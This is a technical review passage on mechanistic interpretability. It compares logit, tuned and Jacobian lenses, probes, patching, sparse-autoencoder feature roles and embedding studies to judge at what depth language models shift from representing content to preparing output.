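### A third entry in the toy model

In the toy model, the stream changed from (1, 2) at the middle layer to (4, 1) at the end, and the logit lens reading changed from "France" to "Paris". If the stream had a third entry and every row of the unembedding gave it zero weight, that entry would not affect any of the scores, however large it was.

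Suppose an early layer looks up the capital and stores it in the third entry. A late layer then uses that entry to add (3, −1, 0) to the stream. In another model, the third entry is always empty, and the late layer looks up the capital itself before adding the same (3, −1, 0). The logit lens gives the same readings as before in both models, even though the late layer only reformats the answer in the first model and finds it in the second.

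The premise about scoring holds by construction, since all three lenses end by multiplying a vector by the unembedding. The premise about hidden content is too strong if it means that the unembedding ignores that content completely, because real unembeddings rarely do. One could recover nearly all of the normalized vector from the logits for the whole vocabulary, just as one can recover the first two entries of the toy stream from scores of 2 for "Paris" and 4 for "France".

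But researchers look at only the top ten or so of the 50,000 scores, or at a few words they have in mind, so they miss content that shifts thousands of scores slightly. A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, namely that some content can't be read from the scores of any small group of tokens. The image experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues fits this version, since their probes recovered an object's color better when given the scores of more tokens.

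### Three lenses on the same vectors

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step. In one prompt, the answer is "red" and the unspoken step is Mars. The table shows what each lens gave and how it ranked in two broader tests.

| Lens | Top tokens on the Mars prompt | Predicting the model's next token | Finding intermediate concepts |
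|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | "red" from 38% relative depth onward | Best | Worst |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" below 58%, later "Mars", then "red" | Middle, through most of the network | Middle |
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Worst, through most of the network | Best |

Someone using the tuned lens would conclude that the model had its answer by 38% depth. With either of the other lenses, the answer appears later, after Mars.

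The early "red" may come from the tuned lens's learned bias. In the toy model, a bias of (3, −1) was enough to make the lens decode the middle state as "Paris", although that state still encodes "France". The same bias turns an empty stream, (0, 0), into (3, −1), and the lens then gives "Paris" a probability of 98%, even though the stream contains no information about the text.

Something like this happens in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the Anthropic team removed the bias there, the tuned lens's readings became almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions in those layers therefore came from the bias, which is the same for every prompt. This strengthens the suspicion that the lens partly causes the early guesses of "the" that Gupta and colleagues found in other models.

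A constant can't explain "red", though, because it would favor "red" on every prompt, so the learned matrix must be responsible. In the toy model, a matrix could halve the France entry and add one and a half times its original value to the Paris entry. That also turns (1, 2) into (4, 1), but only when France is present. The lens itself then converts the country to its capital, perhaps before the model does.

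This kind of lens would probably pass the causal tests that Belrose and colleagues ran, which showed that directions with a large influence on the tuned lens also influence the model. The France direction would influence both, since both use it to predict "Paris". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the tuned lens is better suited to showing what a model will probably predict than what it is computing.

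In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda uses the example of basketball to explain how the lenses differ. A regression, such as the tuned lens, finds what the final layer usually contains when the model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of representing basketball slightly more strongly, a change too small to trigger that further processing.

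The Jacobian lens avoids giving the result of later steps only where those steps are nonlinear or vary enough between prompts to average out. If the toy model's later layers always moved the France entry into the Paris entry by simple multiplication, the Jacobian would include that step too, and its lens would also give "Paris" at the middle layer.

The broader test of intermediate concepts used six kinds of prompts, including arithmetic, rhymes and translation. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. With the tuned lens, the researchers found almost nothing in the rhymes or in a set of word associations, where they applied it at a newline or a period. The next token is hard to predict from those positions, so a lens trained to predict it reveals little there.

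With only three lenses, the reversed ranking is weak evidence of a general rule, since a random ordering would match it one time in six. The tuned lens's training target makes the reversal much less surprising, because it doesn't reward decoding "Mars" if the model goes on to write "red". The test also used only single-token intermediates, so it can't show what all three lenses miss.

### Content without a token

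The most obvious gap is words that take several tokens. When a prompt requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens gets no closer than "phot". The Anthropic team built a substitute called the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, it averaged the model's activations at points where the word was about to appear, then adjusted for what those activations shared with the activations for other words. On 126 prompts, the Jacobian lens found fewer intermediates as their names got longer, but the template lens did about equally well at every length.

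The longer words also affected the model's answers. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian", but it answered "German" after the team replaced the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven". Swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not produce this change. This is good evidence that vocabulary limits what the Jacobian lens can find, although the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer.

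Even with more words, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" wouldn't show how the three are related. A model could also use a quantity without having any word for it active. The team tested this by giving Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width and asking it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking their length, but no number appeared among the top lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. Swapping the lens vectors for the forties with those for the sixties did not change where the lines broke.

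When the team instead asked for the width of one passage, number tokens appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same exchange changed the answer to "65". The pattern held across eleven passages. So the lens shows the count when the model has to report or reason with it, but not when it only has to wrap a line. Someone who looked only at the lens could easily and wrongly conclude that the model counts only when asked.

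To measure how much of a concept the Jacobian lens vectors capture, the team recorded activations after prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. It then approximated each resulting concept vector with 16 lens vectors, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector.

The small part of the concept vector, which lies inside the lens vectors, had most of the effect on verbal reports. The team asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then replaced one item with another using either the inside or the outside part of the vector, scaled to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. It never did so with the outside part when the team also kept that part from reactivating the lens vectors in later layers.

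In the 93% figure, "outside" means outside the best combination of 16 lens vectors. The lens vectors for the whole vocabulary together cover essentially the entire stream, so allowing more than 16 would shrink the remainder. The remainder may also include details other than the concept, such as how the word is spelled. And the test measured success by what the model said, which favors the part chosen for its link to saying words.

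A similar test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, where the concept was never the answer. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the team blocked the outside part from reactivating the lens vectors, exchanging it worked in only 6% of trials. So the part of a concept that the lens can decode matters for reasoning as well as for naming, though the line-width experiment shows that other kinds of processing can work without it.

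### Steering toward answers that a lens can't find

A vector can also represent an operation, such as naming a capital, rather than a particular answer. Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. These vectors come from comparing a model's activations on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding one to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

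In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a country-capital function vector at layer 4 made the model produce the right capital 88% of the time. But when Nadaf applied the logit lens and a tuned lens to the same kind of prompt without the vector, the first token of the capital was among the top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Function vectors for other tasks steered the model with over 90% accuracy, yet their top tokens under the logit lens were nonsense such as "deo" and "oman". Nadaf concludes that function vectors contain instructions rather than answers.

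That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between 88% and 5.6% exaggerates how much the lenses missed. The logit lens's 5.6% comes from the last layer, where its reading is the model's own prediction. The unsteered model wasn't going to output the capital, so the lens correctly didn't show it. The success criteria also differed. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens reading had to show the capital's first token immediately.

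Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering, which is a fairer comparison. For capitals, the lens found the right token in at most 7.8% of cases. If this includes the last layer, the steered model must usually have begun its answer with a different token, perhaps a word or two before the capital or a variant that the scoring missed. A decoder that accounts for effects on later tokens, such as the Jacobian lens, might have done better, but Nadaf didn't test one.

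The tuned lens in this study was also much weaker than the usual kind. Its matrix was diagonal, so it could rescale each entry of the stream and add a constant, but it couldn't mix or swap entries. Nadaf trained it to match the final layer's activations instead of the final prediction. The lens's failure therefore doesn't rule out a simple change of coordinates between layers.

Across 12 tasks and six models, steering and the logit lens both succeeded in 58 of 72 cases. Only steering succeeded in 10, though the paper elsewhere counts 14. Results also differed between models. On an object-color task, steering an instruction-tuned Mistral model raised the logit lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%, so in that case the steered answer did pass through a format the lens could decode.

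In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that concepts the logit lens decoded more accurately were also easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 sets of prompts and five models. This seems to contradict Nadaf, but Billa built each vector by comparing prompts that have a particular answer, such as "France", with prompts that have other answers. Such a vector points toward an answer, and Billa tested whether it made that answer more probable as the next token. Decoding into vocabulary should be a good guide to this kind of steering, but a poor one to steering with vectors that specify which task to perform.

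### Answers that trained probes find earlier

Billa's experiments also address whether content is present before it becomes readable. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens never gave the right answer in layers 0 to 15 on any of five kinds of prompts. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small neural network trained to adjust the vector before unembedding gave the right answer 91% of the time at layer 5. A tuned lens made the answers readable only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens.

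If the answer was already present at layer 5, most of the delay was a change of format. But a trained network can also compute the answer itself. It can complete the sequence just by detecting "Wednesday" and learning that "Thursday" comes next. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the network reached 100% accuracy, while the logit lens reached at most 28%. Billa split the 564 prompts randomly into training and test sets, and there are fewer than 200 countries, so many of the test capitals probably also appeared in the training set.

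Nadaf used a stricter test. No test input appeared in training, and Nadaf also trained a second network as a control, using the same inputs with shuffled answers, to measure how well a probe could do without any real link between inputs and answers. On the object-color task, the main network placed the right color in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are few common colors to choose from.

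With the control, the network could decode the answers in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had worked. The rate for country capitals in Llama rose from 5.6% to 39.6%. Most of the capitals in the test set must have been new to the network, so some of this success may come from names that begin with the same token.

The clearest case was identifying a word's first letter in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The logit lens recovered the letter in only 8.1% of cases. At layer 38 of 42, the network recovered it in 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for the control. So about 90% of the way through the model, the residual stream still contained a fact about the word that the model wasn't about to output.

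However, late readability isn't always a sign of late formatting. For opposites and analogies, Billa's logit lens began to find answers before the trained network reached 50% accuracy. The two thresholds differ, so the order may not mean much, but there was at least no long period in which only the trained network could find these answers.

### Evidence that the lenses find more than output

Vocabulary decoders can show more than a model's upcoming output. Even the plain logit lens found "Mars" on a prompt that the model answered with "red". Exchanging "spider" for "ant" showed that such intermediates also affect the output. This kind of exchange worked less often with logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors in all three sizes of Claude.

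These interventions might work by directly changing the scores of output words. To address this objection, the Anthropic team removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to almost zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and scores on a multiple-choice exam and a sentiment test barely changed.

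So directions found through vocabulary can carry content that the model needs but isn't about to output. The tasks that the model could still do also show the method's limits. Sentiment classification depends on the text's meaning, and the model evidently processed that meaning without the ten concepts that the lens ranked highest.

The Jacobian lens also favors some content for a reason unrelated to missing words, which is that it averages effects across contexts. Suppose one feature raises the score of "good" by 1 in every context, and another raises it by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is 1 for the first feature and zero for the second, even if the model relies on both equally. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the lens favors features like the first, which they call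 coherent. When they changed a task to make its features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. They take no position on whether coherent features amount to a global workspace.

Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from taking later tokens into account. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the team's tests.

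### What a lens score consists of

The words a lens gives also depend on the text used to build it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, built one Jacobian lens from English text and another from Chinese text, then applied both to the same vectors. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London). In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1–10% for two lenses built from different samples of the same language.

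This weakens one argument that models think in English. When Sonnet 4.5 answered a question about opposites in Chinese, the Jacobian lens gave the English word "big" in the middle layers, and swapping "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer accordingly. The swap shows that the direction affects the answer, but a lens built from Chinese text might have given the same direction a Chinese label. Nanda suggests that English tokens may also have longer rows in the unembedding, which would bias the readout toward English. In the toy model, if "France" has the row (0, 2) and its Chinese translation has (0, 1), the rows point in the same direction but score 4 and 2 at the middle layer, so the English token ranks higher.

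To examine what produces such labels, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, which applies a sparse autoencoder to the unembedding matrix instead of the residual stream. The method approximates each row of the matrix as the average row plus a combination of a few learned directions. A token's score is then the sum of an offset from the average row, a contribution from each direction, and a remainder that the approximation misses.

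The toy model's average row is (1, 1). The row for "Paris" is that average plus (1, −1), the row for "France" is the average plus (−1, 1), and the row for "the" is the average itself. At the final state, (4, 1), the average row contributes 5 to every token's logit. The added directions raise the logit for "Paris" by 3, to 8, and lower the logit for "France" by 3, to 2. These are the original logits, each written as the sum of an offset that all tokens share and a term specific to that token.

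Real examples are more informative because one token can have several meanings. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The directions that contribute most to the difference concern software defects. Using eight directions for each meaning, He and colleagues identified which sense of an ambiguous word fit the context about 90% of the time in this model. When they chose the directions using shuffled labels, they were right 41% of the time.

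The method also shows that different words can have a common source. For example, the same direction contributed most to both "London" and "伦敦". At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts but shared the largest direction on 75%. However, among all the cases in Qwen where the two lenses gave different tokens, only 44% shared the largest direction, so the difference is often more than translation.

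The method gives a reasonably accurate account of what a score consists of. In the six models compared, it reproduced 72–81% of the tested differences between scores with the right sign and an error of less than half. The best simpler method did 9 to 17 points worse. However, a different training run can split the same score into a different set of directions.

Sparse Readout Prism can't recover content that the unembedding discards, because all its directions come from the unembedding. In the toy model with a third entry, every row of the unembedding has a zero in that entry, so every direction does too, and the contributions for (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 1000) are identical. The method can explain why a lens gave "bug" rather than "insect", but not what else the vector contained.

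### Which conclusions survive

The logit lens tends to show content later than the model first represents it, because a word appears only once its content is close to output format. The tuned lens can show content too early, because it may perform a computation that the model hasn't performed yet. If a logit or Jacobian lens shows "Mars" at some layer, it is therefore reasonable to conclude that Mars is available by that layer, but not that it first appears there. The case for availability is stronger if exchanging Mars for another planet at that layer changes the answer. With a tuned lens, even the claim that Mars is available needs separate support.

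The order of several steps is more certain than their exact depth. In one arithmetic problem, the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 as depth increases. Each number may be present before the lens can read it, but this delay could reverse the order only if it were much longer for some numbers than for others. Patching also supported the order in this case.

The least reliable conclusions are those drawn from the absence of a clear vocabulary readout. These include conclusions based on the unreadable first third of Claude's layers, the disappearance of "orange" near its top layers, and the uncertain middle-layer predictions cited for the four-stage account.

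The lenses are best at establishing output format, because that is what they measure. A jump in next-token accuracy near the top of a model is good evidence that the vectors there have come to point toward the next token. It doesn't show whether those layers or much earlier ones determined that token, or whether other content is still present, as the first letter was at 90% depth in Gemma.

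## Testing for a boundary without decoding into vocabulary

Researchers can test the criteria for output preparation other than output format by changing part of a model's computation and seeing what else changes, or by comparing a layer's vectors with one another. Neither approach requires decoding vectors into words. Most of these experiments still use the model's output, even if only to check whether an intervention worked.

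### Skipping a layer and checking later tokens

A late layer might compute content that the model uses at later positions, or it might only help predict the next token. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with ten math word problems. They skipped one layer at a chosen position and all earlier positions, but not at later positions. Any change at the later positions must then have come through attention to the altered vectors.

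They measured this change in two ways. The first was how far the model's predictions at later positions moved. The second, which doesn't involve output words, was how much the higher layers' contributions at those positions changed relative to their normal length. For example, if a layer normally adds (3, −1) but adds (3, 0) after the skip, the difference has length 1 and the normal contribution has length 3.16, so the relative change is 0.32.

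Layers in the first half of the model mattered much more by both measures. Skipping a layer in the second half had barely any effect on computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. These exceptions are surprising because few attention steps remain there to carry anything forward. But when the researchers also counted the effect on the current token, the late layers were about as important to the model's predictions as the early ones. The small size of the late layers' additions relative to the residual stream therefore can't fully explain their weak effect on later positions, since the same additions mattered a good deal for the current token.

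The researchers recorded the largest change across positions and prompts instead of the average, so they would still detect a layer that matters only occasionally. This makes the near absence of an effect more convincing, although ten problems is a small sample.

The experiment comes close to directly testing exclusive use, the criterion that a representation affects only the next token. Because the text was fixed, skipping a layer couldn't affect later tokens by making the model write something different. But the experiment tests what a layer adds, not everything the stream contains at that depth. Suppose layer 20 writes "Texas" into the stream and layer 60 adds "Austin". Skipping layer 60 may make no difference to later tokens, yet "Texas" is still in the stream above layer 60, where later positions can read it. This model's layers mostly stop adding reusable content at the midpoint, but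 content added earlier may remain in the stream well beyond it.

A layer can also work on content that only one token needs. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was still using an intermediate result in an arithmetic problem at around 79% depth. If no later token needed that result, this test would count the layers that computed it as output preparation, even though the model was still calculating. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network only refines the predicted distribution. Their main evidence for refinement is the logit lens, whose predictions start approaching the final output at about the same depth.

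At the midpoint, layers' contributions also became smaller relative to the residual stream and changed direction, and both changes can be measured without decoding into vocabulary. Over much of the first half, contributions pointed partly against the stream, which tends to erase information. In the second half they pointed along it, which strengthens what is already there. This seems at odds with Gerstner and Schütze's finding that neurons in the final layers of gated models tend to remove what they detect, though a layer's summed output can behave differently from its typical neuron.

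The smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models gave the same result. The effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the lower layers also seemed to work independently of one another, and the model began combining information across positions only at around layer 40 of 64. A boundary at the midpoint would therefore put the start of this combining in the output half.

The researchers also checked whether models use deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated the average depth of the layers that influenced later positions, weighting each layer by the size of its effect. This average didn't rise with the number of reasoning steps in a question or with the difficulty of a math problem. However, the average would also stay the same if a model used extra layers only for the current token.

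### Changing the letter of the answer

Multiple-choice questions let researchers change the correct response without changing the fact behind it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with four colors as options, listing "yellow" as option A in one version and option B in another. They ran both versions and copied the vector at the last position from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time. If the model then answers B, the copied vector contained its choice.

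In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching changed the answer at layer 24, about 75% relative depth, but not below it. The layers above could still attend to the original prompt, in which A was correct, but they didn't change the answer back to A, which is good evidence of commitment.

Layer 24 was also the main layer on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, though layers 22 and 23 had a small effect there. It seems more likely that layer 24 collects an answer the model has already identified than that the model works out the answer in that layer. If the model worked it out there, we might expect HellaSwag, which requires common sense, to depend on a later layer than the color questions, which only require copying. A single attention head in layer 24 produced most of the effect, which fits this explanation because attention moves information from other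 positions.

The researchers then labeled the options Q, Z, R and X. With these labels, patching clearly promoted the new letters only from layer 29, at about 91% depth. Layer 29 was also decisive when they patched from a prompt with lettered options into one with numbered options, with the correct answer in the same position on both lists. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct answer, and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

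If so, choosing and formatting happen about five layers apart in this model. But "the second option" isn't quite content either, because it depends on how the question lists the answers. The response-dependence criterion counts a representation as output preparation if it changes with the required response, so by that criterion output preparation has begun by layer 24. The experiment can't show when the model computed "yellow", because both prompts have the same correct color and patching its representation would change nothing.

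The patching results rely only on the model's final answer, so they can be used to check the logit lens. The lens scores for the correct letter rose most at layers 26 and 29, at least two layers after patching had begun to switch the answer. With the unusual labels, the prompt didn't contain A, B, C or D, but the lens favored those letters at first and then switched abruptly to the correct set at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28. The researchers don't report one for Llama 3.1 8B, so the late switch may not be general to language models.

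### Changing the language of the answer

Translation separates content from response more cleanly, since the same concept can have an entirely different word in each language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, each with five worked examples. One asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one and recorded the answer. The table shows the typical result across 200 such pairs.

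| Layer patched (of 32) | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The last position encoded the output language by layer 12 (about 38% depth) and the concept from around layer 16 (50%). Patching between these layers changed the language but not the concept.

The model may still have represented the concept before the language, since the concept may have been present much earlier at another position. To test this, the researchers patched the last token of the word being translated, replacing its vectors at a chosen layer and every layer above. The model then wrote "book" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the concept without changing the language. This worked when the replacement started at any layer up to 15. When it started later, changing the original word had little effect, apparently because the last position already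 held the information needed from it.

The vectors at the word's own position also seem to be independent of any one language. Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a concept across prompts with five input languages and five output languages. Patching in this average made the right translation more probable than patching in a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over different worked examples in one language pair didn't produce this improvement, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more data.

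The model could also write definitions from these averaged vectors. These definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as the ones the model wrote when asked about the word normally, or more so. A single vector could therefore support both a one-word translation and a full-sentence explanation, which is about as direct as the evidence from these methods gets that the vector represents content.

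The same experiments provide much less evidence about where output preparation happens. Patching any layer from 17 to 31 gives "libro", the Italian for "book", but the vector could either point toward "libro" already or contain the concept and the language separately. The model might combine the two at 55% depth or at 95%. The order in which the language and the concept appear is also less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where patching the layers that changed only the language had a weaker effect.

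*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design for factual questions in two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM. The researchers copied the last position's vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language. If the English prompt was "France's capital is" and the other was the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is", for example, the model would answer "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín" over a range of layers. At those layers, the vector already specified the language but not the city, which the model took from the Spanish prompt.

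At somewhat earlier layers, the vector specified only the question. When the researchers patched from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is", the model often output "París", with the accent, so the patch had changed the question but not the language. The last position therefore seems to acquire the relation (capital of), then the language, then the answer.

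Fierro and colleagues contrast this order with the translation results, in which the language came first. They attribute this to the last position encoding the task first, since in translation the output language is the task. In both studies the language was encoded before the answer, so the disagreement is fairly minor.

On the factual questions, patching began to transfer the final answer at about the same depth where attention and MLP outputs, when decoded into vocabulary, began to match it. If the answer had been at the last position earlier, in a format that vocabulary decoding couldn't read, patching an earlier layer should have transferred it. So in these models the answer became readable when it arrived at the last position. In Olmo, by contrast, the choice of a letter was in place a few layers before the lens showed it clearly.

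### Changing the script

A model can also write one language in two scripts. Hindi speakers, for example, use both Devanagari and the Latin alphabet, so the required tokens can change while a sentence's words and meaning stay the same. *The Latin Substrate* searched Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads that control the choice of script, by patching one head at a time between the two versions of 50 sentences.

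Five heads stood out, in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30 (63% to 94% relative depth). When the researchers patched all five throughout a 60-token answer, the model switched from Latin script to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Patching only the top three heads or five random heads never caused the switch. Switching from Devanagari to Latin succeeded on 77% of prompts.

Patching the heads only at the first generated token switched just 36% of the answers to Devanagari. The model evidently sets the script again at each token. The layer-skipping results suggest the same, since late layers in Llama models have little effect on later positions. Some answers may have switched because the first Devanagari token became part of the input for the tokens that followed.

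The researchers selected these heads by ranking how much each one shifted the next-token scores between Latin and native-script tokens. This ranking favors heads that have a strong effect on their own. An early head that detected the prompt's script and passed that information on through many other heads might have had only a small measured effect. The experiment shows that late heads can control the script, but the choice of script may occur much earlier in the model.

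Content also isn't held as constant as the design suggests, because the main test checked only which script the model produced. When asked in romanized Marathi to tell a short story, the model began describing something made with five or six ingredients. With the heads patched, it wrote in Devanagari about something supposedly popular in Gujarat. The patch changed the script, but these answers can't show that the patch preserved meaning, because the model had already misunderstood the request without it.

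### Features that detect words and features that produce them

Changing the response shows where the whole network becomes sensitive to it. Another approach is to sort the features found by a sparse autoencoder by role. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly track words in the text, from output features, which mainly make the model produce particular words. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total.

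For each feature, the researchers applied the logit lens to its direction and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. To get the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then took the best-ranked token on the list and calculated

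(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

with and without the amplification. The output score is the difference. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th loses less than half a percent from the rank term. The score is close to the probability that amplification gives to one of the feature's words.

A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It was active on "primary", which was also at the top of its list. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Moderately amplifying it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

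Most features scored high on no more than one measure. In the first half of both models, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. From about 66% relative depth onward, the pattern reversed. Features between the halfway point and 66% tended to score low on both.

These results bear on output format and, to a lesser extent, exclusive use, since the output score counts only the next token. They depend on vocabulary decoding more than any others in this section. Amplifying a feature is a causal test, but the logit lens determines which words count as a success. Strongly amplifying the "primary" feature made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature had a large effect on the output, but its output score was near zero because "school" was not one of the words that counted.

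The low scores in the middle layers are ambiguous for the same reason. A feature for France might be active on "Louvre" and "croissant" and have "France" at the top of its word list. Its input score would be zero, because neither word is on the list. If the model used the feature to find the capital, amplifying it might raise "Paris" instead of "France", so the output score would also be low. The middle layers may be full of such features, or the lens may give poor word lists there.

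Not every late feature promotes words, either. When Arad and colleagues steered the model's writing using only features from roughly the last 40% of layers, the generated texts contained an average of about 0.8 words from a feature's list. Keeping only features with high output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. The late layers evidently contain other features too, so even if output features become common at 66% depth, not everything past that depth is output preparation.

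A version of this test could avoid the lens by measuring how well each feature's activity predicts the current token and the next token in the text. It would still classify features by their relation to words, but those words would come from the text rather than the unembedding.

### Embeddings and the shape of the middle layers

Some tests measure how useful a layer's vectors are for purposes other than producing the model's output. Search engines and classifiers often represent a text by a single vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as grouping texts by topic. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often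 near the middle.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialized for its training objective. This fits the idea that output preparation displaces content near the top, but an embedding can get worse without losing information. Suppose two sentences on different subjects have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the final layers add 10 to the third entry of both because both continue with "the", the vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The sentences would now look nearly identical in a test that compares directions, although the first two entries still encode their subjects. A trained probe could easily recover the subjects, much as probes on the last layer recovered details of images in Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiment.

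A later study, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), reports a different pattern. Scores on tasks from the same collection rose through the early layers, dipped at intermediate depths and recovered near the top. The best results typically came from the last few layers, though not always the final one. In the layers where scores dipped, information about the specific words in the text was hardest to recover, but results on tasks that depend on meaning did not improve correspondingly.

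In both studies, the final layer isn't reliably the best, but the results differ on how far below it the best layer lies. Until someone explains this difference, it is risky to use the peak in embedding quality as evidence that content peaks at the midpoint. Classification, search and similarity tasks also need different information, so averaging over a different set of tasks could move the peak.

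Intrinsic dimension is another measure that doesn't use output words. It is a geometric measure of roughly how many independent ways a set of vectors varies. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of two, even though the sheet takes up three dimensions of space. Cheng and colleagues, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the intermediate layers of language models.

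This may not contradict the compression that Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured in the middle of such models, because a single very long vector can lower their measure. Neither measure shows what the variation represents. A peak could reflect a rich description of the text or many possible continuations, and a fall near the top could have several causes besides the start of output preparation.

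The change that the Anthropic team found with ambiguous inputs, at around 38% depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also mostly independent of vocabulary. But that experiment concerns where the model settles on one interpretation of an input, not where it starts preparing a response. A model that has taken "bank" to mean the side of a river may still have to choose between "steep" and "muddy" as the next word. Output preparation can also begin before interpretation finishes. In the translation experiment, the last position held the output language before it held the concept.

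### Comparing the depths

The table gives the approximate relative depth of each change. Layer-numbering conventions could shift some of these figures by a few percentage points.

| Test | Model | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | Llama 3.1 70B | Layers mostly stop affecting later tokens | 50% |
| Translation | Llama 2 7B | The last position contains the output language | 38% |
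| Translation | Llama 2 7B | The last position contains the concept | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Olmo 7B Instruct | The correct option is fixed | 75% |
| Multiple choice, unusual labels | Olmo 7B Instruct | The correct symbol is fixed | 91% |
| Script | Llama-3.1-8B | Heads control the script | 63–94% |
| Feature roles | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Features mostly promote words | 66% onward |
| Embeddings | Several, including Pythia and Llama 3 | Embeddings are most useful | Often near 50%, or in the last few layers |

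Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth generally matched best. This gives some support for comparing models by relative depth, but they tested only one pair of models from one family, so the result can't rule out larger differences between families such as Llama and Olmo.

Even allowing for such differences, the tests don't identify a common boundary. Their results range from 38% to above 90% of model depth, and in Olmo alone, the option is fixed at 75% and its symbol at 91%. The results differ mainly because the tests detect different events. A model can represent the instruction to answer in Italian long before it represents an Italian word, and it can select an option before it represents the option's symbol.

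Format can come before or after content, depending on which of these events counts as format. Information about the kind of answer required tends to appear early. The output language preceded the answer in both translation and factual recall, and in Gupta and colleagues' experiments the set of permitted answers appeared before the choice among them. Converting the answer into a particular symbol can happen much later, as it did with the unusual labels in Olmo. The heads that control script are also in late layers, although researchers' search method may have favored late heads.

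This complicates the use of response dependence as a criterion. A vector that encodes "answer in Italian" changes with the required response, so by this criterion output preparation starts at 38% depth in Llama 2 7B. But the instruction to use Italian is also stated or implied in the prompt and applies to every word of the answer, so it fits the definition of content just as well.

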